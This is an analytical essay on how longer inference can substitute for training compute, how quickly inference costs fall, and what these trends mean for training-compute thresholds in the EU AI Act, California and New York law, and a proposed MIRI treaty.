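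Ruiloba Portilla checked the exchange rate against recent models, using test results from the company Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He grouped the results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models produced, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Both token counts are totals for the whole test.

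1,600,000 ÷ 111,300 ≈ 14.4, and log₁₀ 14.4 ≈ 1.16

Saving one order of magnitude of training compute therefore took about 1.2 orders of magnitude more tokens. The post gives the figure as 1.4, but that would mean about 25 times as many tokens. Both values fall within the range Villalobos and Atkinson proposed.

The agreement is weaker than it appears, partly because the training-compute groups are wide. Each covers half an order of magnitude, so the training compute of two models from groups a factor of 10 apart could differ by a factor of 3 to 30. The groups also contain models from different companies and dates, so some of the difference in tokens may come from better training methods.

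Another difficulty is that Villalobos and Atkinson measured compute, while Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens. A token takes more arithmetic in a model with more active parameters. If a developer uses ten times the training compute and increases parameters and data equally, the larger model has about 3.2 times as many parameters. The smaller model then produces 14.4 times as many tokens, but each takes less than a third of the arithmetic, so its inference compute is only about 4.5 times as high, a difference of 0.7 orders of magnitude. If the two models have the same number of active parameters and the stronger one was just trained on more data, the weaker one uses the full 14.4 times as much inference compute. Attention adds to the arithmetic when the reasoning is very long.

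### Plateaus and differences between tasks

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison because the same company released them on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train. It has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active for each token, while the smaller one has 21 billion, with 3.6 billion active. Each of its tokens therefore takes only about 1.4 times as much arithmetic. Ruiloba Portilla compared the models at low and high reasoning effort and calculated how quickly each one's score rose:

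gain = (score at high effort − score at low effort) ÷ (log₁₀ tokens at high effort − log₁₀ tokens at low effort)

The larger model scored higher at any given number of tokens. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much from extra tokens as the smaller model did. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer-service tasks. The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder tests. Each gain is calculated from only two data points, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

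Ruiloba Portilla's comparison implies that inference replaces training least effectively on hard, long tasks, although he concludes the opposite at one point. If a small model gains less than a large one from the same increase in tokens, longer reasoning can't close the gap between them. Inference can still help a lot on a hard task, but it helps heavily trained models more.

He also found plateaus in models from every period he examined. On four tests, covering science, mathematics, broad expert knowledge and long documents, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and the runs with the most tokens usually didn't score highest. Each curve combines results from different models, so it doesn't show exactly where any one model would stop improving, and a weak model that produces a lot of text can make the end of the curve fall. The analysis also leaves out generating repeated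 attempts and selecting among them, the technique that could let inference compute replace the most training compute.

Newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the tests their scores keep rising up to a larger number of tokens before levelling off. The rate at which scores rise with more tokens shows no consistent trend. Ord notes that on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI test, OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, and scores were still rising. According to Epoch AI, training and inference compute can replace each other over a range that is often a few orders of magnitude wide. Training compute therefore still limits what a model can do, but that limit is well above the model's performance when it answers briefly.

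### Where companies use their compute

The final training run for a released model uses a small part of a developer's compute. Before that run, the company tests ideas at various scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the final runs' share at three companies. The estimates for two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, draw on documents they published when they went public in January 2026.

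| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models. The shares are of spending rather than FLOP. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Denain and Wu point out that a follower who knows which ideas work can skip many experiments. MiniMax's higher share would fit this explanation, but Z.ai's wouldn't.

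Reinforcement learning has become a larger part of final training runs. Ord roughly estimates that it added only about 1% to the compute used for pre-training in the first reasoning models. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. Much of the compute for reinforcement learning is used for inference, because the model has to attempt each task before the training process can reward it.

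Serving users also takes a large share of compute spending. Epoch AI used reports in *The Information* to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion, about 40% of the total, on inference for customers. If final training runs took the same share of research compute as they did at OpenAI, they made up about 6% of Anthropic's total compute spending. The inference figure comes from a reported profit margin and is approximate.

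Total spending on compute has since grown. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to the investment research firm Sacra. It spent $18.8 billion over the first nine months of the year, more than four times as much as in the same period of 2025. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. These figures don't separate spending on training from spending on serving users.

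### Paying at every use

Training compute is a one-off cost, however many people use the model afterwards. Inference compute grows with every answer. Adding the constants from the two rules of thumb to a formula in Ord's original essay gives:

total compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens + post-training + 2 × parameters × tokens per answer × number of answers

Suppose a developer has a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, that gives 1,000-token answers. The developer wants the capability that ten times the training compute would bring. It could train a new model with 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the data. Training would then take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 6 × 10²⁴, and each answer would take about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Or it could keep the old model and let it produce 30 times as many tokens, which would take 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer.

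The larger model needs an extra 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training and saves about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP on every answer. It uses less compute overall after about 10 billion answers, which a popular service can easily exceed. But for only 1,000 answers, the longer reasoning takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total, about a ten-millionth of the compute needed for the extra training. Extra inference is therefore most attractive to people with a few valuable questions.

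Ord argues that this difference affects deployment in several ways. When a company finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference compute, the company can run only 1% as many, so the model has less immediate effect on the world. The first systems to match people at some job might cost more than those people, which would give researchers and governments time to study the systems before they spread. Users who can pay for more inference get better answers, whereas more pre-training improves the model for everybody.

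Stolen or open-weight models become less valuable to anyone who wants to run them on a large scale, because the parameters don't come with the chips needed for long reasoning. They become more valuable to a person who wants help with one dangerous task, such as Ord's example of finding the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. That person could afford a lot of inference for a few questions, and more of the available models would then be strong enough to help.

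Companies with many users have good reason to do the opposite and use more training compute to save inference compute. They can train a smaller model on more text than would give the best performance for the training compute, so that each answer takes less compute. Meta did this with Llama 3, which it trained on 15 trillion tokens. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer could cut inference compute by a factor of 10 by using about 100 times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have been shrinking, relative to the size the Chinchilla study recommends for their training compute, by a factor of 0.58 a year. Such models use less compute per answer by default, and a user willing to pay for longer reasoning may be able to get much better results from them.

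### Whether the cost persists

Ord doubts that AI companies can avoid the compute that long reasoning requires. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he compares two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the improvement from 100 times as much inference compute.

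Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Ord estimated that a similar improvement would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute, or about a million times as much reinforcement-learning compute. Reinforcement learning was still a good investment at first because it used so little compute to begin with. After Grok 4, however, another tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute would multiply the total cost of training by 5.5. Ord therefore expected further progress to depend mainly on longer inference, which companies have to pay for at every use and whose cost they can't spread over more users.

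Denain agrees that reinforcement learning works largely by letting models use longer outputs, but disputes how large the burden is and whether it will last. OpenAI's graphs cover early systems, with few points and no numbers on their horizontal axes. In a later study of reinforcement learning at smaller scale, the same proportional increase in compute raised scores more than twice as much with a newer method as with a standard one. Ord's factor of 10,000 could therefore be much too high for current methods. Ord's premise that pre-training had stalled also looks outdated, since OpenAI's progress in pre-training sped up sharply in early 2026.

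Denain's main objection is that the cost of any fixed capability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Denain estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

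He expects some limits to this trend. A model may need a minimum number of parameters to work well as an agent, whatever its training. Distilled models also seem to do better on tests than in unfamiliar situations, which would mean the true price declines are smaller than the measured ones.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of these prices, combined test results from Epoch AI with archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025 to calculate what it cost to run each model through an entire test. This cost includes the extra tokens that reasoning models produce, which a comparison of prices per token would miss. The study estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Including all models almost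 halved the estimated rate.

| Source | What it measures | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of running a test at a given score, 2024–2025 | 5× to 10× |
| Denain | cost of a fixed capability, rough judgement | 5× to 10× |
| Epoch AI | price of inference at a fixed score | 9× to 900×, median 50× |
| Ruiloba Portilla | cost of running Artificial Analysis's set of tests | median 73× |

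The higher figures have known weaknesses. Epoch AI's range of 9× to 900× comes from an earlier study that Denain himself considers poor evidence, because it doesn't account for reasoning models and could be skewed by developers tuning their models to the tests. Ruiloba Portilla does count tokens, but his results depend heavily on which models are included. A weighted average of his trend lines gives 32,000× a year, mostly because one line starts with o1, which was very expensive. Without that line, the average is 27× a year.

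Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because prices fall at different rates for different levels of ability. In the study by Gundlach and colleagues, the price of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. New capabilities seem to get cheaper quickly at first and more slowly later. A rate of 5× to 10× a year is a sensible assumption over several years, but it could be too low for the first year after a capability appears.

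Prices also fall because competition reduces profit margins and newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. To separate these effects from reductions in the amount of computing needed, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any cloud company can offer, and divided the price trend by the improvement in hardware. They estimate that the computing needed falls by about 3× a year. This estimate is more useful than the price trend for someone who can't buy newer chips.

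The same study also supports part of Ord's argument. The cost of achieving a given score fell steeply, but the average cost of running a test stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Testing some models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, cost thousands of dollars. Inference therefore stays expensive for anyone who always wants the best capability, though not for someone content with last year's.

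Total use is rising as well. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing 3- to 4-fold a year, and demand about 10-fold. Long agent runs need fast memory and fast connections between chips as well as raw computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

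### Using inference to train the next model

A developer can avoid running long reasoning at every use by training a new model on the results. The simplest way is to generate synthetic data. A reasoning model attempts many mathematical proofs or programs, a computer checks them, and the developer adds the best ones to the next model's training data. For work that can't be checked automatically, such as essays, a model could write many pieces, edit them repeatedly and assess the results. Models can also discard the worst of the existing human text. Ord considers these uses of inference compute fairly ordinary because they mainly provide the good data that larger pre-training runs need.

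He takes more interest in repeating the process, which researchers call iterated distillation and amplification. DeepMind used it in 2017 for AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go without human examples. AlphaGo Zero started as a network with random parameters that took in a board position, suggested moves and estimated who would win. The training then repeated two steps:

1. Amplification: two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a search procedure called the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, so the moves were better than the network's own first suggestions.
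2. Distillation: further training adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the results of the games. The network became stronger without any search, and the next round of searching started from this higher level.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. With search, it was rated 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, it was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a professional. Distillation had moved a great deal of ability into the parameters, but search still added more than 2,000 points.

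For a language model, amplification would mean long reasoning or many attempts, and distillation would mean training a new model to give the same final answers without the long reasoning. The new model could then reason at length from a better starting point. Each round might take much less time than a new pre-training run. If the process worked, the deployed model could be highly capable even with short answers that take little compute, and the exchange rate at deployment would be a poor measure of how much inference had gone into its abilities. A broad legal definition of training compute would normally include that inference, because the developer used it to make the model.

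It is uncertain how far this would take language models. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, but most tasks people give language models have no such test of success. The process might work in mathematics and programming but fail elsewhere. It could also stop improving the models after a few rounds, or require a larger model each time to learn from the previous one's output. Reports suggested that OpenAI had trained o3 partly on the output of o1, but in October 2025 Ord noted that no company had yet been seen successfully using the full repeated process on language models.

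Public data can't show whether companies are running this loop, because they don't publish how they produce their training data. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the conditions for it are in place, since models are getting smaller relative to their training compute and the price of long reasoning is falling fast. Both trends would also occur if companies only wanted to serve customers more cheaply, so they are weak evidence that anyone is running the loop. But they do reduce its cost. If the price of reasoning falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, then after two years a developer could generate the same amount for 1/25 to 1/100 of the original price, and use the savings to produce more data or select it more strictly.

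## What the two trends do to training-compute thresholds

The training-compute thresholds in today's AI laws determine which models create extra legal duties for their developers. None of them limits the size of a training run, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, has proposed an international agreement that would do so. Better algorithms and longer inference both reduce the training compute needed for a dangerous capability, so a fixed threshold misses a larger number of dangerous models each year. But training runs are also growing, so the same threshold catches more models that are well behind the frontier.

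### Thresholds in force and proposed

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency at frontier AI companies, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The revoked Executive Order 14110 used the same figure. MIRI's proposal, which Ruiloba Portilla describes, has three much lower limits, including a separate one for post-training.

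| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect of exceeding it | What counts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | extra duties | pre-training, post-training, non-public synthetic data | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | duties | original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | duties | as in California | state legislature |
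| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | reports to the government | training; unclear for fine-tuning | Secretary of Commerce |
| MIRI, monitored | 10²² | declaration, approval and oversight | training run | states in the agreement |
| MIRI, post-training | 10²³ | forbidden | post-training run | states in the agreement |
| MIRI, strict | 10²⁴ | forbidden | training run | states in the agreement |

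None of these rules counts the inference compute that customers use after a model's release, even when it improves the model's answers. The rules do count much of the inference that improves a model's parameters during development. The AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help site for companies, says developers must count the compute they use to generate synthetic data, unless the data are public. The EU, California and New York all count the compute used for reinforcement learning.

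Heim and Koessler preferred to count only pre-training compute, partly because scaling laws relate it to performance and partly because developers repeat fine-tuning many times. But leaving out the rest would halve the total for a model like Grok 4.

The Commission treats everything a developer adds after a large pre-training run as part of the same model. A model released at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cross the EU threshold once its developer had used another 2 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning, even if it sold the result under a new name. When another company modifies the model, that company normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

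No counting rule includes everything that contributes to a model's ability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that developers can save compute by building on earlier models, and that the law may not count all of the earlier work. The paper proposes adding an estimate of the saved compute to the total. Such estimates are rough because they come from experiments researchers designed for other purposes.

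A developer in the EU must estimate a model's training compute before starting a large pre-training run. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. A lower figure of 10²³ FLOP helps identify general-purpose models, whose developers have lighter duties such as documenting the model and summarising its training data.

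The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without a new law, and has been under pressure to do so since at least 2025. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the figure (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The Commission was therefore still using a threshold chosen in 2023 when it began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

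### How soon a capability falls below a threshold

The catch-up efficiency rate determines how long a threshold keeps covering a given capability:

months = 12 × log₁₀(compute first needed ÷ threshold) ÷ log₁₀(yearly rate)

For a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP, the results are:

| Fall in training compute per year | Months until it takes 10²⁵ FLOP | Months until it takes 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
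| 3× | 25 | 50 |
| 10× | 12 | 24 |
| 16× | 10 | 20 |
| 60× | 7 | 13 |

At the working rate of 10× a year, a developer could match the first model after a year without reaching the EU threshold. The time is shorter for a capability that first took just over a threshold's worth of compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Another developer could match it with less than California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP after 18 months at 3× a year, or a little over 8 months at 10×.

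Longer inference shortens these times further. If it replaces a factor of 10 in training compute, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP to train takes 10²⁵ from the start, so the EU threshold gives almost no protected period. The requirement falls to 10²⁴ FLOP after the time shown in the middle column of the table, which is 12 months at a rate of 10× a year. This substitution requires 10 to 100 times as much inference compute for every answer.

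Adding the two effects probably overstates the problem. The faster efficiency estimates come from years in which models began to reason at length, so they already include some of the gain from inference. Applying a full factor of 10 for inference on top of an efficiency rate of 16× or 60× counts some of that gain twice. Inference compute is also a weak substitute for training compute on some tasks, and adding more stops helping once a model's scores level off.

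The delay still has some value when a threshold triggers duties. If the first developer to reach a dangerous capability is above the threshold, it has to test for that capability and tell the regulator about serious incidents. The regulator then has perhaps a year to prepare before developers below the threshold catch up. It can lose that time if someone reaches the capability first with a smaller model, below the threshold, and a lot of inference compute.

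Under MIRI's ban, by contrast, nobody could legally train the 10²⁶-FLOP model. Followers would have no stronger model to distil from and less compute for testing new methods, so efficiency would probably improve more slowly than it does now. It would still improve, since Barnett found that about half of recent pre-training innovations needed little compute. If the rate fell from 10× to 3× a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods would come within the 10²⁴ limit after about four years instead of two. If extra inference compute reduced the training compute needed by another factor of 10, it would take about two years.

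The separate limit on post-training, 10²³ FLOP, is a tenth of the compute allowed for the whole training run, and it closes off some of the other routes. In reinforcement learning, each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate and another 6 to train on. Within the limit, a model with 100 billion parameters could generate and train on about 125 billion tokens, or roughly 6 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each. The limit easily allows reinforcement learning on the scale of the first reasoning models, which used about 1% as much compute for it as for pre-training, but not anything like Grok 4's equal split between the two.

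### Models behind the frontier

According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate it increases tenfold every 20 months, so a threshold that once covered only the leaders soon covers many others. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and none known to exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI counted more than 30 above 10²⁵ by June 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross the EU threshold within months.

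There are fewer models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and it is often hard to tell whether a particular model is one of them. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so most figures are outside estimates. GPT-5, one of the best-known models of 2025, was trained with an estimated compute of about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a fifth of Grok 4's. A small error in that estimate could put GPT-5 on the wrong side of the American thresholds. The developer knows the true figure, but the public can't tell from outside estimates whether the law covers the model.

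MIRI's strict limit would cover many more models. By the usual formula, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2024, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10²⁴. Both models are below the EU threshold and anyone can download them, but a developer could not legally repeat either training run under the proposed agreement. Even a training run the size of gpt-oss-20b's, at 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, would need approval.

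The EU threshold is also becoming affordable for much smaller companies. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, renting chips for 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million. With hardware giving 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, the price would fall to about $3 million by the end of 2026. Experiments and discarded runs would make the full budget several times higher. Even so, the falling price weakens one of the original arguments for thresholds, that they apply only to companies rich enough to comply. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns in *EU AI Act* that compliance costs are rising for developers whose models exceed the threshold but are far smaller than the best-known ones.

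Such a developer can ask the Commission to remove its model from the category. It has to provide evidence that the model doesn't match the most advanced models, such as benchmark results or forecasts based on smaller training runs. The duties continue while the Commission considers the request, and the Commission has wide discretion to refuse it. The procedure helps if the threshold wrongly covers a few models, but if it wrongly covers dozens, companies and officials have to spend a lot of time on individual exceptions to a rule that was meant to be simple.

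Whether the threshold covers too many models depends on its purpose. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 is only a fiftieth the size of Grok 4's. But even if efficiency improves by 3× a year, that run would produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the threshold. The developer may be far behind its competitors and still have a model stronger than any the negotiators had seen.

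The AI Act doesn't fully resolve this conflict. Its legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a model can leave the category because others have overtaken it. But the 10²⁵ figure stays the same as models improve. Raising it would bring it closer to the legal test, but would also exempt models that may be capable of causing serious harm, because a model's ability to help with cyberattacks doesn't become less dangerous when a rival releases a better one.

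### The criticisms and the case for a filter

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. More training compute doesn't always bring more risk, and much of what a model can do depends on how people use it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) extends this criticism to longer inference, software that lets a model use tools and work as an agent, and compression that allows strong models to run on consumer hardware. He argues that, because of these developments together, training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier.

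That is true if it means that training compute doesn't determine capability by itself. But Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget he examined. Mertens and colleagues attributed most of the difference between frontier models to training compute, although they left out reasoning models. Training compute is only a loose guide to any single model's capability, but the two are still strongly related across a wide range of training runs. A model trained with 10²² FLOP is very unlikely to match one trained with 10²⁶ by the same methods, however long it reasons.

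*The Inference Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, raises three problems. Developers can reach frontier capabilities without triggering the extra duties by combining a training run below the threshold with heavy inference. Safety tests that use a fixed inference budget can miss what a model does when it reasons for longer. And companies may hide a model's reasoning from outsiders, though even visible reasoning isn't a reliable account of how the model reached its answer. Agents make all three problems worse because they run for longer and take actions as they go.

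Only the first of these is a fault in thresholds. The other two also affect a regulator who ignores compute and examines models directly. If a company tests a model with 10,000 tokens per question and a customer later uses a million, the company may have fully met its duty to test without knowing what the customer can do. The paper recommends evaluating models at several inference budgets and keeping records of their reasoning in regulated uses.

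Heim and Koessler respond to Hooker that a threshold is only an initial filter, which can misclassify many models and still be useful. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious error, because the regulator may not hear about the model until it causes harm, and the two trends make this error more common.

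A filter should therefore be set low, with light duties for the developers of the models it selects. The EU threshold triggers somewhat heavier duties, because the developer of a model that crosses it must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and secure it, as well as submit a notification. Heim and Koessler nevertheless considered the Act mostly consistent with their advice, because developers can adjust their precautions to the risks they find.

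The argument that a threshold is only a filter doesn't support a ban, because no later test can correct the result. MIRI's limits can instead be defended on the grounds that rival countries can check the size of training runs more easily than they can check a judgement about capability, and that a low enough limit leaves room for error. Ruiloba Portilla also argues that gains from inference level off, so a training limit still caps what a model can do. But his analysis left out repeated attempts, and he had too little data to tell whether the gains are lasting longer among models trained with the same amount of compute.

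Any threshold also depends on companies reporting their training compute honestly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to verify these figures. An open letter to EU leaders made the same complaint in November and urged the EU to build the capacity to check the figures itself (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

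### Moving the threshold

The most obvious fix is to revise the figure regularly. The EU's legal process is quick enough for this. After the Commission adopts a change, the European Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object. If the compute needed for a capability falls 10× a year, it falls by a factor of 1.8 in that time. The delay so far has come from the decision itself, which the Commission has been discussing for more than a year. Ansari points out that the AI Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically. In California, a state department has to recommend changes to the definition every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

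A regulator might lower its threshold because algorithms have improved, or raise it because more small developers are crossing it or because there is evidence that the models it covers are harmless. Heim and Koessler say the right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can defend itself. Ansari describes a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, this tenfold increase would let new models with that capability escape coverage a year earlier.

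If the aim is to keep a particular capability above the line until the next revision, the threshold needs a margin for both trends:

threshold = compute needed now ÷ (saving from inference × yearly rate^years until the next revision)

Suppose a capability now takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year. With a further factor of 10 allowed for inference, the threshold would be 10²⁴ FLOP if it is revised annually and 10²³ if it is revised every two years. It also depends heavily on the rate of improvement, which is uncertain. With annual revisions, it would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ at 3× a year and 2 × 10²³ at 50×. A margin large enough to be safe would cover many ordinary models, so it is practical only if the first duty is light, such as a notification.

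A threshold could instead follow the frontier, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. If the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, and if the largest run then grew fourfold each year, the threshold would reach 8 × 10²⁶ after two years. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, and it fits the AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models. But companies could no longer be sure of their duties in advance, because a rival's training run could change them, and the regulator would need to know the size of runs that companies keep secret.

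A relative threshold is also a poor way to control a fixed danger. If catch-up efficiency improves 10× a year, a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in two years. By then the threshold would have risen to 8 × 10²⁶, so developers could reach the capability with 1/160 of the compute that would bring them under the rules.

### Counting inference

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that thresholds account for inference compute beyond the amount that makes the most efficient use of training and inference compute combined. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, and that in mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times as much reduces it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A regulator could use such figures to convert a model's inference compute into an equivalent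 amount of training compute.

A developer might train a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and let customers use 100 times the normal amount of inference. If matching a tenfold increase in training compute takes 10 to 100 times as much inference, this has the same effect as multiplying the training compute by 10 to 100. The model would then count as anything from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Any figure in that range is above the EU threshold, but the regulator couldn't tell whether the model was above California's.

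The main difficulty is that inference compute depends on how a model is used. One customer may need only a short answer, while another may run the same model for days. With an open-weight model, the developer may never learn how anyone uses it. A regulator could count the largest inference budget that the developer offers, but the result for the same model would then vary with who was selling access to it. And if nearly all models now reason at length, most would get a similar adjustment. Lowering the threshold for all models would be simpler and have much the same effect.

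Regulators could also impose requirements on inference. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it and found that major providers already use the basic technology for 15 of them. None was adequate against a capable government running the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove restrictions built into the model, although restrictions on the provider's platform may remain. The ratings are mostly Ansari's own judgement, and a technology can be in commercial use without being reliable enough to enforce the law. They suggest that controls on inference could supplement a training threshold when people use a large commercial service, but would help little once the model runs elsewhere.

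### Measuring capability instead

A draft of California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to keep a compute threshold simple while preventing better algorithms from making it less effective. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the draft covered any model that could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. The rule would therefore have adjusted to the actual rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improved 10× a year, a developer would reach that level with about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2026, while at 3× a year it would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

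This is a threshold in effective compute, which Heim and Koessler consider a better guide to risk than ordinary compute but much harder to measure. A developer can add up its planned operations before training starts, but to compare its model with those of 2024, it has to forecast benchmark scores, and it may have reasons to forecast low ones. The benchmarks also become less useful as models approach perfect scores. Legislators dropped the comparison from the final bill in favour of a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a minimum training cost of $100 million.

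Article 51 of the AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria include the amount of training data, the number of parameters, the number of registered users, and how autonomously the model works. A developer has to wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider. This power could cover a small model with unusually strong abilities, including one that depends on long inference.

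Designation can be more accurate than a compute threshold, but it usually comes later. The Commission needs to know about the model first, and developers don't have to notify it of models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. It can request technical documentation from most of these developers, though those with open-source models may be exempt from preparing any. By the time officials have tested an open-weight model, thousands of people may have downloaded it. Designation therefore works best as a supplement to a threshold low enough that the Commission already knows which models to examine.

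Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre have proposed using a model's reach, meaning how many people use it, as a further sign of risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Better algorithms and longer inference would not make this measure outdated, and it would identify models whose mistakes could affect millions of people. But reach can't be measured before release, and it would miss a little-known model that a few people use to do great harm.

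In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested another measure. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability, and that a company should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's report *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text:

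perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would require further safeguards for any model whose perplexity falls below a set level.

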